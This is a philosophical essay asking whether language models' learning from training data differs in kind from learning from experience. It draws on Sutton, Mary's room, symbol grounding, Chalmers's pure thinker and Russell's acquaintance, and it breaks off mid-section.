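# Whether learning from data differs in kind from learning from experience

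## Data, experience and what a difference in kind would be

A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its abilities come from training data, a stored collection of examples, mostly taken from people's writing, that developers use to adjust the program. People and other animals are ordinarily said to learn from experience. These may be different kinds of learning, or one kind with different inputs. The answer bears on what language models can know and whether their words are about anything.

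In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the computer scientist, who won the 2024 Turing Award and helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards that follow its own actions. Sutton said that language models learn from training data and therefore not from experience, because they learn from "something that will never be available during its normal life". By experience he meant doing things and seeing what happens. Patel replied that this seemed to be only a difference in wording, and asked whether school isn't also training data. Sutton took back the "never", but called formal schooling an exception and a poor basis for a theory of learning.

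The claim is puzzling, because textbooks in Sutton's own field treat data as a form of experience. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's (2014) book on machine learning, describes the input to a learning algorithm as "training data, representing experience". In *Machine Learning Basics*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville use a standard definition from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, by which a program learns from experience E if its performance at some tasks, by some measure, improves with E. They add that most algorithms "simply experience a dataset", and one of their examples is a table of four measurements from each of 150 iris plants. A program that fits a formula to this table has experienced it, in the textbook sense, without any contact with the plants. The *Introduction* to another textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning*, counts both observational data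 and interactions with an environment as experience. Goodfellow and his co-authors distinguish reinforcement learning because it adds a feedback loop between the learner and what it experiences, but they use the word "experience" both for this and for learning from a fixed dataset.

A learning rule takes in numbers and changes the learner, whether the numbers come from an old file or from something that just happened. Using "data" and "experience" interchangeably is therefore more than loose vocabulary.

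### How developers make a language model

Developers cut text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a neural network made of many layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each unit adds up its inputs according to these weights, applies a simple function and passes the result on. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Learning consists of changing the weights.

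The first and largest stage is pretraining. At each position in a huge stored body of text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares them with the token that really comes next. The measure of error, the loss, is

loss = −log p(next token, given the tokens before it)

In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model predicts the word after "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the next word is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 with natural logarithms. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. The loss would be zero if the model gave the correct word a probability of 1.

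Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

In the example with four words, the network produces a score for each word and turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a word's score is the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the right one. For "all", the right word, the slope is 0.44 − 1 = −0.56, and for the other three it is 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A step downhill therefore raises the score of "all" and lowers the others, most of all the score of "the", which was the most probable of the wrong words. The training program works backwards from these slopes through the layers to find the slope for every weight.

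The training program then discards the model's guess and supplies the true token before the model predicts the next one. Engineers call this teacher forcing. The model's predictions during pretraining therefore don't affect the text that follows.

After pretraining alone, a network can continue text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner note, does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, using methods known together as post-training. In instruction tuning, they use the same loss as in pretraining on a chosen collection of requests with good responses. In preference alignment, people choose the better of two responses, and training makes the preferred response more likely. In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, and a score for the attempt determines how the weights change. According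 to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn through reinforcement learning to reason, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

In its simplest form the rule for reinforcement learning, applied to every token of an attempt, is

change in weight = step size × reward × (slope of log p(token) with respect to that weight)

If the reward is set to 1, this rule has the same form as the pretraining rule. It differs in that the token comes from the model's own output instead of a stored text, and a reward determines how strongly, and in which direction, the token changes the weights. The arithmetic does not distinguish inputs that are data from inputs that are experience. If Sutton's contrast is real, the difference must lie in where the inputs come from, what they connect the learner with, or what happens in the learner besides a change of weights.

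After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the model still adapts to its input. A user who puts two worked examples into a request will often get a better answer to a third problem of the same sort. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning, in which performance improves although only the network's activity has changed.

### What the leading models of 2026 learn from

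Much of the argument about language models concerns a system that has learned only from text, which describes older models or an idealised one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Transcripts, captions and other descriptions replace part of the audio and video, so the model received some of those hours as text, but OpenAI does not say how many. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a similar mixture for an earlier Google model, with text, code, images, audio and video in pretraining, followed by instructions, human preferences and reinforcement learning.

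OpenAI trained the new model partly on text, images and sound generated by its earlier models, including GPT-5.6. It also used records of people's interactions with ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. Each record reaches the new model as a stored example like any other, but it began as an exchange in which an older model acted and someone responded.

The text-only model is still worth arguing about because it isolates what text alone can contribute. Applying a conclusion about it to GPT-6 Astra requires a further argument.

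### Three meanings of "experience"

"Experience" has at least three meanings, and a waking person usually has all three kinds at once. It can mean felt experience, a conscious episode that is like something for whoever has it, such as the taste of coffee, a pain or the look of a red wall. It can mean sensory contact, causal input from things in the world through senses or sensors, as opposed to descriptions of those things. And it can mean interaction, in which a learner acts, observes what follows and changes as a result.

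A person can have felt experience while learning about something without being in sensory contact with it or interacting with it. Suppose a woman on a train in Norway reads a guidebook to Lisbon. Reading feels like something to her, and she may picture the trams as she goes. But she sees only the book, and she doesn't interact with the city, because nothing she does with the book changes Lisbon in a way that then affects her. When she arrives home, she knows which hill the castle stands on. She had experiences while learning this, but she did not learn it from any experience of Lisbon.

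Sensory contact and interaction can occur separately. A program that learns to predict traffic from a fixed camera above a Lisbon street has sensory contact with the city but does not interact with it, and few people would suppose that the program feels anything. A chess program that improves by playing against itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did, has interaction but no sensors.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, similarly separates three aspects of sensing: input from the outside world, felt sensory experience, and picture-like mental representation. He gives ordinary cases in which each is missing. Mental imagery needs no current input, unconscious perception involves input without feeling, and digital sensors need not represent anything in a picture-like way. He also mentions that defenders of language models could reply that a text channel is itself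 a sort of sense. But sensory contact is always contact with something, and the example of the reader on the train suggests that a text channel puts a model in contact with text, while leaving open how the model is related to the castle.

Sutton's complaint uses the third meaning. It would apply even to a model that had seen every photograph ever taken, because looking at stored photographs is not acting. Current training includes images, which provide sensory contact, though secondhand, since someone else chose where to point the camera. It also includes rewards for tasks, which provide interaction, though often with a program that checks answers rather than with the physical world. Neither is direct evidence about whether the model feels.

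### Locke, Hume and Kant

The classic statement of the view that knowledge comes from experience is John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Locke compared the mind at first to white paper and traced all its ideas, the materials of thinking, to sensation, in which outer things act on the senses, and reflection, in which the mind notices its own workings. On this view, a child who has never tasted a pineapple has no idea of that taste. David Hume made the doctrine stricter in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), holding that every simple idea first comes from a simple impression that it resembles. An impression is a vivid perception such as a sight, a taste or a passion. Chalmers points out that, with a few modest assumptions, this implies that someone who has never been able to sense cannot think. Hume allowed an exception, since he thought someone who had seen every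 shade of blue but one could probably form the idea of the missing shade from its neighbours. Neither philosopher had much reason to distinguish felt experience from sensory contact, because the two occur together in the humans they had in mind.

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), agreed that knowledge begins with experience but denied that all of it comes from experience. Hume had argued that we never perceive one event causing another; we only see one repeatedly follow the other and come to expect it. Kant answered that the mind has to supply some of the order itself. It supplies space and time, the forms in which it perceives anything, and concepts such as cause, which connect what it perceives. Without these, he thought, sensations would never become experience of objects. "Thoughts without content are empty", he wrote in a line that Chalmers quotes,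 adding that perceptions without concepts are blind. Experience in Kant's sense therefore depends on both the input and what the learner brings to it. This complicates comparing data with experience, because the same input may teach one learner a great deal and another nothing.

### A test for a difference in kind

Patel suspects that the dispute is about words, but we can only check this if "difference in kind" has a definite meaning. Two ways of learning differ in kind if a learner can learn something one way that it could not learn at all the other way, or if what it learns is about different things in each case. If one way is only faster or needs fewer examples, they differ in degree.

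Suppose a program learns about apples only from black-and-white photographs, in which some red apples and some green ones come out exactly the same grey. The program cannot learn to tell these apart, however many photographs it sees. A program with blurred colour photographs will eventually learn to, though it may need a great many. To compare two hypotheses, a learner can divide the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. If every possible set of examples is equally probable under both, as with the identical greys, this ratio stays at 1 no matter how much data the learner has. If each independent example favours the true hypothesis by a factor of only 1.01, as a blurred photograph might, a thousand of them favour it by 1.01 to the power of 1,000, which is about 21,000.

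By this standard, some striking contrasts are differences of degree. Jurafsky and Martin estimate that children must learn seven to ten words a day to reach an adult vocabulary by the age of twenty. Millière and Buckner observe that language models train on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. This huge gap in efficiency does not show that children learn anything the models cannot. Even a gap that would take more text than humanity has ever written to close counts as one of degree, although an engineer might reasonably treat it as permanent.

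The other half of the test is what learned states are about. A photograph of one identical twin is of her, even if her sister would have produced the same print, because she was the one in front of the camera. Likewise, two learners might give the same answers to every question while their inner states were about different things, or while one learner's states were only about text. A difference in kind may also hold for some subjects and not others, such as for water but not for arithmetic. Chalmers finds it plausible that having certain concepts, such as that of water, requires some connection with one's surroundings, but much less plausible that having the concept of the number two always does.

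The two halves of the question also need different evidence. Millière and Buckner allow that a model's data and training objective plausibly limit what it can learn, and mathematical proofs can establish some limits before training begins. But they warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. Most questions about a model's abilities therefore need experiments on the trained model. Experiments are less able to settle what the model's states are about, just as examining the twins' identical photographs would not reveal which twin sat for each.

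Felt experience is the hardest difference to judge by this test. If a person feels something while learning and a model does not, the two differ greatly, and the difference may matter a good deal to how people should treat them. But their learning differs in kind only if the feeling changes what the learner can come to know, or what that knowledge is about.

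## Experience as something felt

Someone who thinks that feeling separates learning from experience from learning from data can argue like this:

1. There are things a learner can learn only by undergoing them.
2. To undergo something is to have a conscious experience of it.
3. A language model has no conscious experience during training.
4. So there are things that a language model cannot learn in training.

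The argument works only if "undergo" keeps one meaning throughout. In everyday use the word doesn't always imply feeling, since a bridge can undergo stress without feeling anything. The second premise is therefore best read as a definition. The first then has to mean that a learner can learn some things only by feeling them. The usual candidates are the look of a colour and the taste of a food.

### What Mary gains

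In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and learned about colour from lectures on a black-and-white television. Mary knows "everything in completed physics, chemistry, and neurophysiology", in Jackson's words, as quoted in Alter's *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*. Then she leaves the room and sees a red rose. Most people's reaction is that she learns what it is like to see red.

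Jackson used the case to argue against physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle all the facts. He reasoned that if Mary knew every physical fact and still had a fact to learn, then some facts are not physical. He later gave up this conclusion, but the question about learning doesn't depend on it. *Mind and Illusion* describes the intuition behind the case as the thought that nobody can deduce from physical information how colours look to us. Like the text a language model learns from, Mary's lectures are a stored collection of descriptions that other people prepared, but hers include every physical fact.

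*I, Large Language Model* (França 2025, Blog of the APA) describes a hypothetical case even closer to that of a language model. A woman born without taste or smell reads everything ever written about food. She learns to describe the flavour of any dish, even one nobody has cooked, and her descriptions match what other people taste. França finds it hard to believe that she experiences anything substantial as she writes them, beyond analogies with her other senses. If the story is coherent, her lack of taste and smell makes no difference to the descriptions she can produce. Research on colour knowledge in blind people and in language models bears on whether a real learner could do as well.

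The claim that a learner must experience red to know what it is like is too strong if taken literally. Hume's missing shade of blue is one exception, and Alter discusses others. In a case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, lightning rearranges Mary's brain into exactly the state that seeing a rose would have left it in. She has never seen red, but she seems to know what it is like as well as anyone who isn't currently looking at it. A surgeon could produce the same result. Dennett also imagines RoboMary, a robot whose colour system is locked to shades of grey. She works out what state a red tomato would have put her in, and puts herself in it. Alter replies that RoboMary used physical facts to put herself in a state that already contains knowledge of what red is like, rather than deducing that knowledge from the facts.

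Gradient descent isn't deduction either. It changes a network's weights directly, so in one respect it is more like the surgeon than the lecturer. So even if nobody can reason from descriptions to what red is like, training on descriptions might still leave a network in the right state, though there is little reason to expect it to. The surgeon copies a brain that has seen red, whereas training on text changes a network only in ways that improve its predictions of text. França's food expert shows how someone might get all the words right without the experience.

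What Mary gains when she sees the rose determines how much cannot be learned from data. If she gains a new fact, then two hypotheses about how red looks fit everything in her lectures equally well and, as with the grey apples, more lectures would never change the odds between them. There would be such a fact for every kind of experience. None of these facts would be about tomatoes or light, however, and Mary's physics would be as good as anyone's.

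The philosopher David Lewis denied that there are any such facts. *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis 1983) argues that knowing what Vegemite tastes like consists of being able to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict one's own behaviour by imagining, for instance whether one would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) adds the ability to remember the experience. To explain why lessons don't produce these abilities, Lewis had earlier described a machine with two parts. One part, a data bank, stores what people tell it and reasons about it. The other makes a template of any pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. If someone gives the machine a full description of a pattern it has never encountered, it still has no template. Lewis writes that "it lacks an ability but it doesn't lack information".

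The machine in this example need not feel anything. A network that learns from photographs could form a template for red, so on Lewis's account, data that include pictures might supply part of what Mary gains. But only a creature with experiences can recognise or imagine the experience of red, which is different from recognising red things. Other abilities on the list have substitutes. For example, a program that had processed thousands of restaurant reviews might predict quite well who will want a second helping, without imagining any taste.

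Critics doubt that this kind of knowledge is an ability. Alter imagines John, who has seen red but can't imagine, recognise or remember it after a brain injury. He recovers these abilities without seeing red again, which suggests that he had the knowledge all along. Coleman, in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, objects that to settle whether Mary gains only abilities, we have to ask whether she learns a fact, which was the original question. Some philosophers add that knowing how to do something is a way of knowing that something is so. Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, suggests that Lewis could answer this last objection.

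Another possibility is that Mary gains a new concept of a fact she already knew. Suppose a hiker knows from her map that the hut by the lake stands at 1,400 metres. When she reaches it, she can think "this hut stands at 1,400 metres". The fact is the same, but she could not have had that thought at home. Similarly, Mary can now think of the experience of red as "this", where before she could think of it only in the terms of brain science. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*, call this the New Knowledge/Old Fact View. On this view, no facts are beyond the reach of data. Mary's new thoughts are about the same thing as her old ones, so after the lectures she lacked only a way of thinking about it.

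Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, hold instead that Mary becomes acquainted with red, much as someone might meet a neighbour they already knew all about. These accounts can be combined. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, Lewis accepted that Mary might gain acquaintance and new means of representation as well as abilities. Each account allows that seeing red gives Mary something her lectures did not, which is enough for a difference in kind. However, only the new-fact account counts what she missed as a truth about the world.

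### Choosing an experience in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that someone deciding whether to have a first child cannot apply standard decision theory in the usual way. In that theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The value of having a child depends partly on what being a parent is like for her, which she can't know until she is one. Parenthood may also change what she cares about, so that the person who lives with the decision has different preferences from the person who made it.

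A woman deciding whether to have a child can ask other parents. If 70 out of 100 people much like her say they are glad they had children, she has some reason to put the probability that she will be glad at around 0.7. L. A. Paul thought that such figures can't replace a person's own grasp of what she is choosing, and that she can reasonably decide only whether she wants to find out what it is like. Paul may be right about how people should choose, but the estimate of 0.7 is still knowledge, and a language model that had learned from very many parents' accounts might produce a better estimate than the woman could. Data can therefore provide a good deal of information about how an experience will turn out, even if they don't convey what it is like.

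### Learning without awareness

Felt experience might also matter to learning by helping to produce it. The lightning case suggests that it doesn't, because the brain state is enough in that case and feeling is only the usual way to reach it. If so, people should be able to learn some things without being conscious of them, and psychologists have tried since the 1960s to show that they do.

Arthur Reber's experiments used an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which letters may follow which. People studied strings that obeyed the rules, such as XMXRTTVTM, usually thinking they were in a memory test. The experimenter then told them there were rules and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They did better than chance, although they couldn't say what the rules were. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of such research, cites a later experiment in which ten people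 were right 65% of the time when they said they were guessing, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Reber concluded that people absorb the grammar unconsciously. In *Synthetic grammar learning* (1990), Perruchet and Pacteau proposed instead that people consciously remember pairs of letters and prefer strings made of familiar pairs. In one experiment, people who had studied only a list of the pairs judged new strings as well as people who had studied whole strings. In another, people were very poor, though still better than chance, at rejecting strings whose pairs were all legal but in the wrong places. In a third, the pairs people could recognise were enough to explain their scores on a standard grammar test. Much of what looks like knowledge of rules may therefore be conscious knowledge of fragments.

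The psychologist David Shanks objects more generally that tests of awareness are too weak to show that anyone is unaware. In *Regressive research* he describes a review of 67 experiments in which people searched for a target on a screen and became faster when layouts repeated. None of the experiments found significant awareness of the repetition, but when Shanks and two colleagues pooled the results, they found a small but clear awareness effect of about 0.16 of a standard deviation. The average test had only about a 20% chance of detecting awareness when it was present.

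Picking out the people who score lowest makes matters worse. If a test is noisy, the best estimate of a person's true score is

estimated true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect test. Suppose chance is 50%, the group averages 60% and someone scores 50%. She looks unaware. But with a reliability of 0.2, the estimate of her true score is 60 + 0.2 × (50 − 60), or 58%. According to *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, half of a sample of 18 experiments used awareness measures whose reliability was negative or close to zero. This weakens the case for unconscious learning without showing that all learning is conscious.

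### Learning to blink

Eyeblink conditioning allows a more direct test. The experimenter plays a tone and then blows a puff of air at the eye, and after enough repetitions people blink at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still playing when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops at least half a second before the puff. The slides *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems* summarise experiments that Robert Clark and Larry Squire published in 1998 and 1999. Over 120 trials, a puff followed one sound but not another. With trace conditioning, only people who had noticed which sound predicted the puff learned to blink at that sound. With delay conditioning, people who hadn't noticed learned too. Amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for conscious memory, learned normally in delay conditioning but failed in trace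 conditioning. However, the groups of healthy people had only three to nine members, and the 1998 study had only four amnesic patients for each procedure.

A later experiment by the same laboratory compared people's expectations with their reflexes. Before each trial, people rated how likely a puff was. After several puffs in a row they tended to expect none, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. In delay conditioning, the 20 participants became more likely to blink after a run of puffs, even though they expected the next puff less. In trace conditioning, the 18 participants were more likely to blink when they expected a puff more. Clark's interpretation is that a simple circuit in the cerebellum is enough for delay conditioning, while trace conditioning also needs conscious knowledge.

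Other laboratories have mostly failed to find delay conditioning in unaware people. In *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, Lovibond and colleagues (2013) tested 166 students, 82 with delay and 84 with trace conditioning, and disguised the link between tone and puff as part of a listening task. The 114 students who scored at least four out of five on a questionnaire about the link showed clearly stronger conditioning than the rest, by the same margin in both procedures. The other 52 showed slight conditioning that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055) and was weaker still under a stricter definition of "unaware". This result deserves more weight than Clark and Squire's early ones because the study had many more participants. However, the difference between blinking and expectation is still hard to explain if one conscious system does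 all the learning.

Awareness might still be a by-product of learning, or attention might cause both. *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* (2016) reports an experiment in which many people attended to the signals but never noticed that they predicted a puff of air, and these people did not learn to blink. When the experimenters explained the link in words, awareness and blinking increased sharply. In this experiment, then, a description improved a bodily response that many people had failed to learn from repeated puffs of air. In *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 81 people who heard a word, felt a vibration on one hand and then heard either a neutral sound or a loud noise. Certain combinations of word and hand predicted the noise. Only the 50 people who worked this out showed learning in their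 brain activity. But they already differed from the other 31 in signs of attention before the first loud noise, so attention may have produced both the awareness and the learning.

Even if conditioning always required awareness, it would be awareness of a relation, which is different from feeling. Everyone in these experiments heard the tones and felt the puffs or vibrations, including those who learned nothing. The successful learners also had knowledge they could report. It is an open question whether that knowledge helped because it was conscious or because it was available to the rest of the brain, so the experiments don't show that feeling itself contributes to learning.

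### Open-ended learning as a sign of consciousness

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed a different connection, in which one kind of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning, is evidence that an animal is conscious. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) define it by five features in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*. The animal can learn about a compound stimulus, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing thing with a certain smell, and the stimulus can be new to it. It can also link one learned signal to another, learn across a gap in time, as in trace conditioning, and quickly revise what a signal is worth, for example when a predator appears at a food source.

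They list eight capacities that most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness in a living thing: sharing information widely across the brain, binding features into objects, selective attention, representing the world and the body, integrating information over time, evaluating things as good or bad, acting with a body, and telling self from other. They argue that an animal needs all eight for unlimited associative learning. On present evidence, they conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods such as honey bees and fruit flies, and octopuses and their relatives have this kind of learning, though nobody had tested any of these animals for the full set of abilities at once. They also predict that people who can't consciously see a flash, because it is too brief or too well masked, should be unable to learn about it in these demanding ways, though simpler conditioning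 may still work.

In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, Gottlieb (2024) argues that the evidence is less neutral than it looks, because trace conditioning clearly counts in favour of consciousness on only a few theories. He also cites an experiment that found trace conditioning in sleeping people. Theorists who think that a state is conscious only if the creature represents that state to itself reject the list of eight capacities from the start. Birch and colleagues reply that nobody has given convincing evidence that consciousness requires such representation. More importantly for the present argument, Gottlieb adds that a conscious perception may help an animal learn because of some other property, such as being widely available in the brain, rather than because it is conscious.

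The proposal's defenders acknowledge that it has few consequences for machines. An animal that fails at this kind of learning may still be conscious, and success shows consciousness only if the animal's abilities evolved. Birch and colleagues accept that engineers might build a system that learns in an open-ended way and has none of the eight capacities. If they are right, evolution may have first produced such learning through consciousness, even though it can be produced in other ways.

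### Whether training feels like anything

The remaining premise is that a language model feels nothing during training. Most discussion concerns models in use. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2022) found no strong evidence that the models of the time were conscious, but thought that their general abilities gave some initial support to the idea. Those abilities are much wider now, so they support it more than they did. A model's own reports of feelings are weaker evidence, since its training text contains many descriptions by people of theirs. As reasons for doubt, Chalmers listed features that models may lack, including a biological body, senses, unified agency and recurrent processing, in which a system's later states feed back into earlier stages.

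França grants for the sake of argument that the right computations would be enough for consciousness, but still concludes that any inner life in a language model would be empty, because human experience is built from sensing and moving. This argument fits text-only models better than those that also learn from images and sound. His food expert is conscious throughout, so her case supports a gap in what a model might experience, not a complete absence of experience. Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, argues that if thinking has a feel of its own, independent of the senses, then consciousness doesn't require sensing. Whether thinking has such a feel is disputed.

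During pretraining, a model's inputs come from the training text rather than its own output, a method called teacher forcing. When the model writes an answer, or attempts a problem during reinforcement learning, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next step. A theory that treated this loop as the kind of feedback consciousness requires could therefore count a model as conscious in use and in reinforcement learning but not in pretraining. The premise that training is unconscious is plausible, but no experiment has settled whether any of these stages feels like something to the model.

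Even if a text-only model felt something while processing descriptions of red, it would not gain what Mary gains from the rose. She was conscious throughout her lectures, but they did not give her the experience of red she needed.

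## Experience as contact through the senses

When Mary saw the rose, light from something red reached her eyes for the first time. This contact might matter to learning even if the feeling that came with it does not, because contact with roses may be what makes a word or thought refer to roses. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to what it refers to, and many researchers believe only the senses can provide it.

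### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads her only to more characters she doesn't understand. If she already speaks another language, she might eventually decipher the characters, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, by relying on what she already knows about the world. Someone learning Chinese this way as a first language would have nothing to rely on.

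Harnad's solution was to connect a small stock of basic words to kinds of things that the learner can pick out with her senses. She can then learn other words from definitions. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise the first zebra she sees. So on Harnad's account, a learner can get most of her vocabulary from text, provided that she learns some of it through her senses.

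The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a similar story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can still pass as her correspondent by replying with vague praise. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Those intentions usually concern things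 outside language, so a learner that receives only the expressions has only one side of the relation.

Together the two stories suggest this argument:

1. A learner's words mean something only if some of them are connected to things other than words.
2. Learning how words relate to one another does not connect them to anything else.
3. Only the learner's own sensory contact with things can make the connection.
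4. A model that learns only from text has no sensory contact with anything but text.
5. So the words of such a model mean nothing.

The octopus's failure to help with the bear matters less to Bender and Koller's argument than it seems. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, ask what would happen if the octopus had also spent twenty years connected to the transatlantic internet cable. It would have read a great deal about bears and sticks and could probably give useful advice, though it still couldn't recognise a bear. The original octopus failed because it had too little text, which is a difference of degree. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* recalls that Bender and Koller also thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", which models have long since done. Predictions of poor performance no longer support the argument, so if it is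 right, it must be right about what the words refer to.

### Chalmers's pure thinker

In rejecting the third premise, Chalmers takes up the more general question of whether anything could think without senses. He opposes what he calls the sense-thought thesis, which holds that, necessarily, anyone who thinks a thought was able to sense when they thought it or earlier. He counts any one of outside input, feeling or picture-like representation as sensing, which makes the thesis easier to defend. To apply to machines, the thesis also has to cover all possible thinkers. Aquinas said that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, but he meant human intellects, and he believed that angels think without senses.

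Chalmers needs only one possible exception to refute the thesis. He defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar being, a man created floating in empty space with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who perceives nothing but would still affirm that he exists. The floating man isn't a pure thinker, though, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers's own example is a machine without inputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

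Such a machine seems conceivable. Chalmers then uses the principle that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, which he calls a defeater. For example, water without hydrogen would have seemed conceivable until the discovery of what water is made of showed that it is impossible. Scientists might similarly discover that all human thinking depends on some hidden state that requires senses. Chalmers replies that a machine that lacked this state but met every ordinary condition for thinking would still be thinking, or at least doing something just as good, which he jokingly calls "schminking". He also sees no convincing candidate for the hidden state.

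He considers five theories that might supply one. Each has a weak version about some thoughts and a strong version about all thoughts. Only the strong version would rule out a pure thinker.

- Concept empiricism holds that concepts consist partly of sensory experience or representation. This is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of the strong version for humans, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another sort.
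- Externalism holds that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers accepts this for thoughts about water but not for every thought about the number two.
- The extended mind thesis holds that tools such as notebooks can be part of someone's thinking. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark originally argued for it by comparing such tools with processes inside the head, so their argument assumes that some thinking happens without tools.
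- Embodied and enactive theories hold that thinking consists partly of processes in the body or of movement. Arithmetic may require mental action, but it is hard to see why it would require limbs.

### What a being without senses could not think

A pure thinker could also think that it exists and use concepts such as object, cause, law and truth. It could suppose that something causes its thoughts, or that there are quantities related by certain laws. Chalmers calls such a being largely a structuralist, because it could describe how things are related without knowing much about what they are like.

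He concedes that it would have at most a partial understanding of red, painful and loud, and would lack a full grasp of bodily concepts such as walking and dancing. It would not know how to ride a bicycle. It could describe space mathematically but would miss whatever part of our concept of space comes from perception. It might get a concept of time from noticing one thought follow another. It couldn't think "that one" of an object in front of it. It probably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water either, since nothing would link it to them.

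A pure thinker/talker can also receive and produce language, but has no other senses. Chalmers argues that language removes many of the limits. The thinker/talker could come to think about Obama from sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", much as a newspaper reader can think about people she has never met. Its grasp of red, of bodily action and perhaps of space would remain incomplete. Chalmers claims that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from being thinker/talkers, though he doesn't claim that they are.

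A defender of grounding can dispute the step from what we can conceive to what is possible. People could conceive of water without hydrogen because they did not know what water was. We know far less about thinking than chemists know about water, so our failure to find a defeater is weak evidence that none exists. Chalmers accepts that someone might still discover one. A defender can also object that the example assumes what is in question. We can easily imagine a machine that changes symbols according to the rules of arithmetic. But we can imagine it judging that one plus one is two only if we suppose that its symbols are already about numbers, which is what Harnad wanted explained. I find this the better objection, but the defender also has to explain how symbols can be about the number two, which nobody sees or touches.

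In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for structural thought, in an objection to Bertrand Russell. Any three things stand in some order, so someone who claims only that three things do so is merely claiming that at least three things exist. Chalmers's thinker can say more, because it can require the order to be one of cause and effect. That reply works only if a being without senses can have the concept of cause. Kant, who thought that the mind supplies this concept, could accept that more easily than Hume, who traced every idea to an impression.

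The defender is safest giving up the claim about all thought and keeping it for colours, bodily skills and perceived space, where Chalmers largely agrees. Even there, models that take in images raise a puzzle. A program can spell out an image file as text, and a powerful model might handle both versions equally well. It would be odd if one version gave the model a sensory concept and the other did not. Chalmers leaves the question open but leans towards saying that a text-only model processing the translated file might be sensing. In the terms used here, the translated file does provide sensory contact, since it came from a camera and nobody described the scene. Ordinary prose is different, because a person has already decided what to mention.

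### Learning from what other people saw

Most of the text in a training set exists because someone saw, heard or did something and wrote about it, or repeated what others had written. The text therefore contains a great deal of second-hand sensory experience. Russell's distinction between two kinds of knowledge in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) helps to show what this can provide. We know something by acquaintance if we are directly aware of it, without inferring anything. We know it by description if we know it only as the thing that fits some description, such as "the first chancellor of the German Empire". Russell thought we can understand a statement only if we are acquainted with everything that makes it up.

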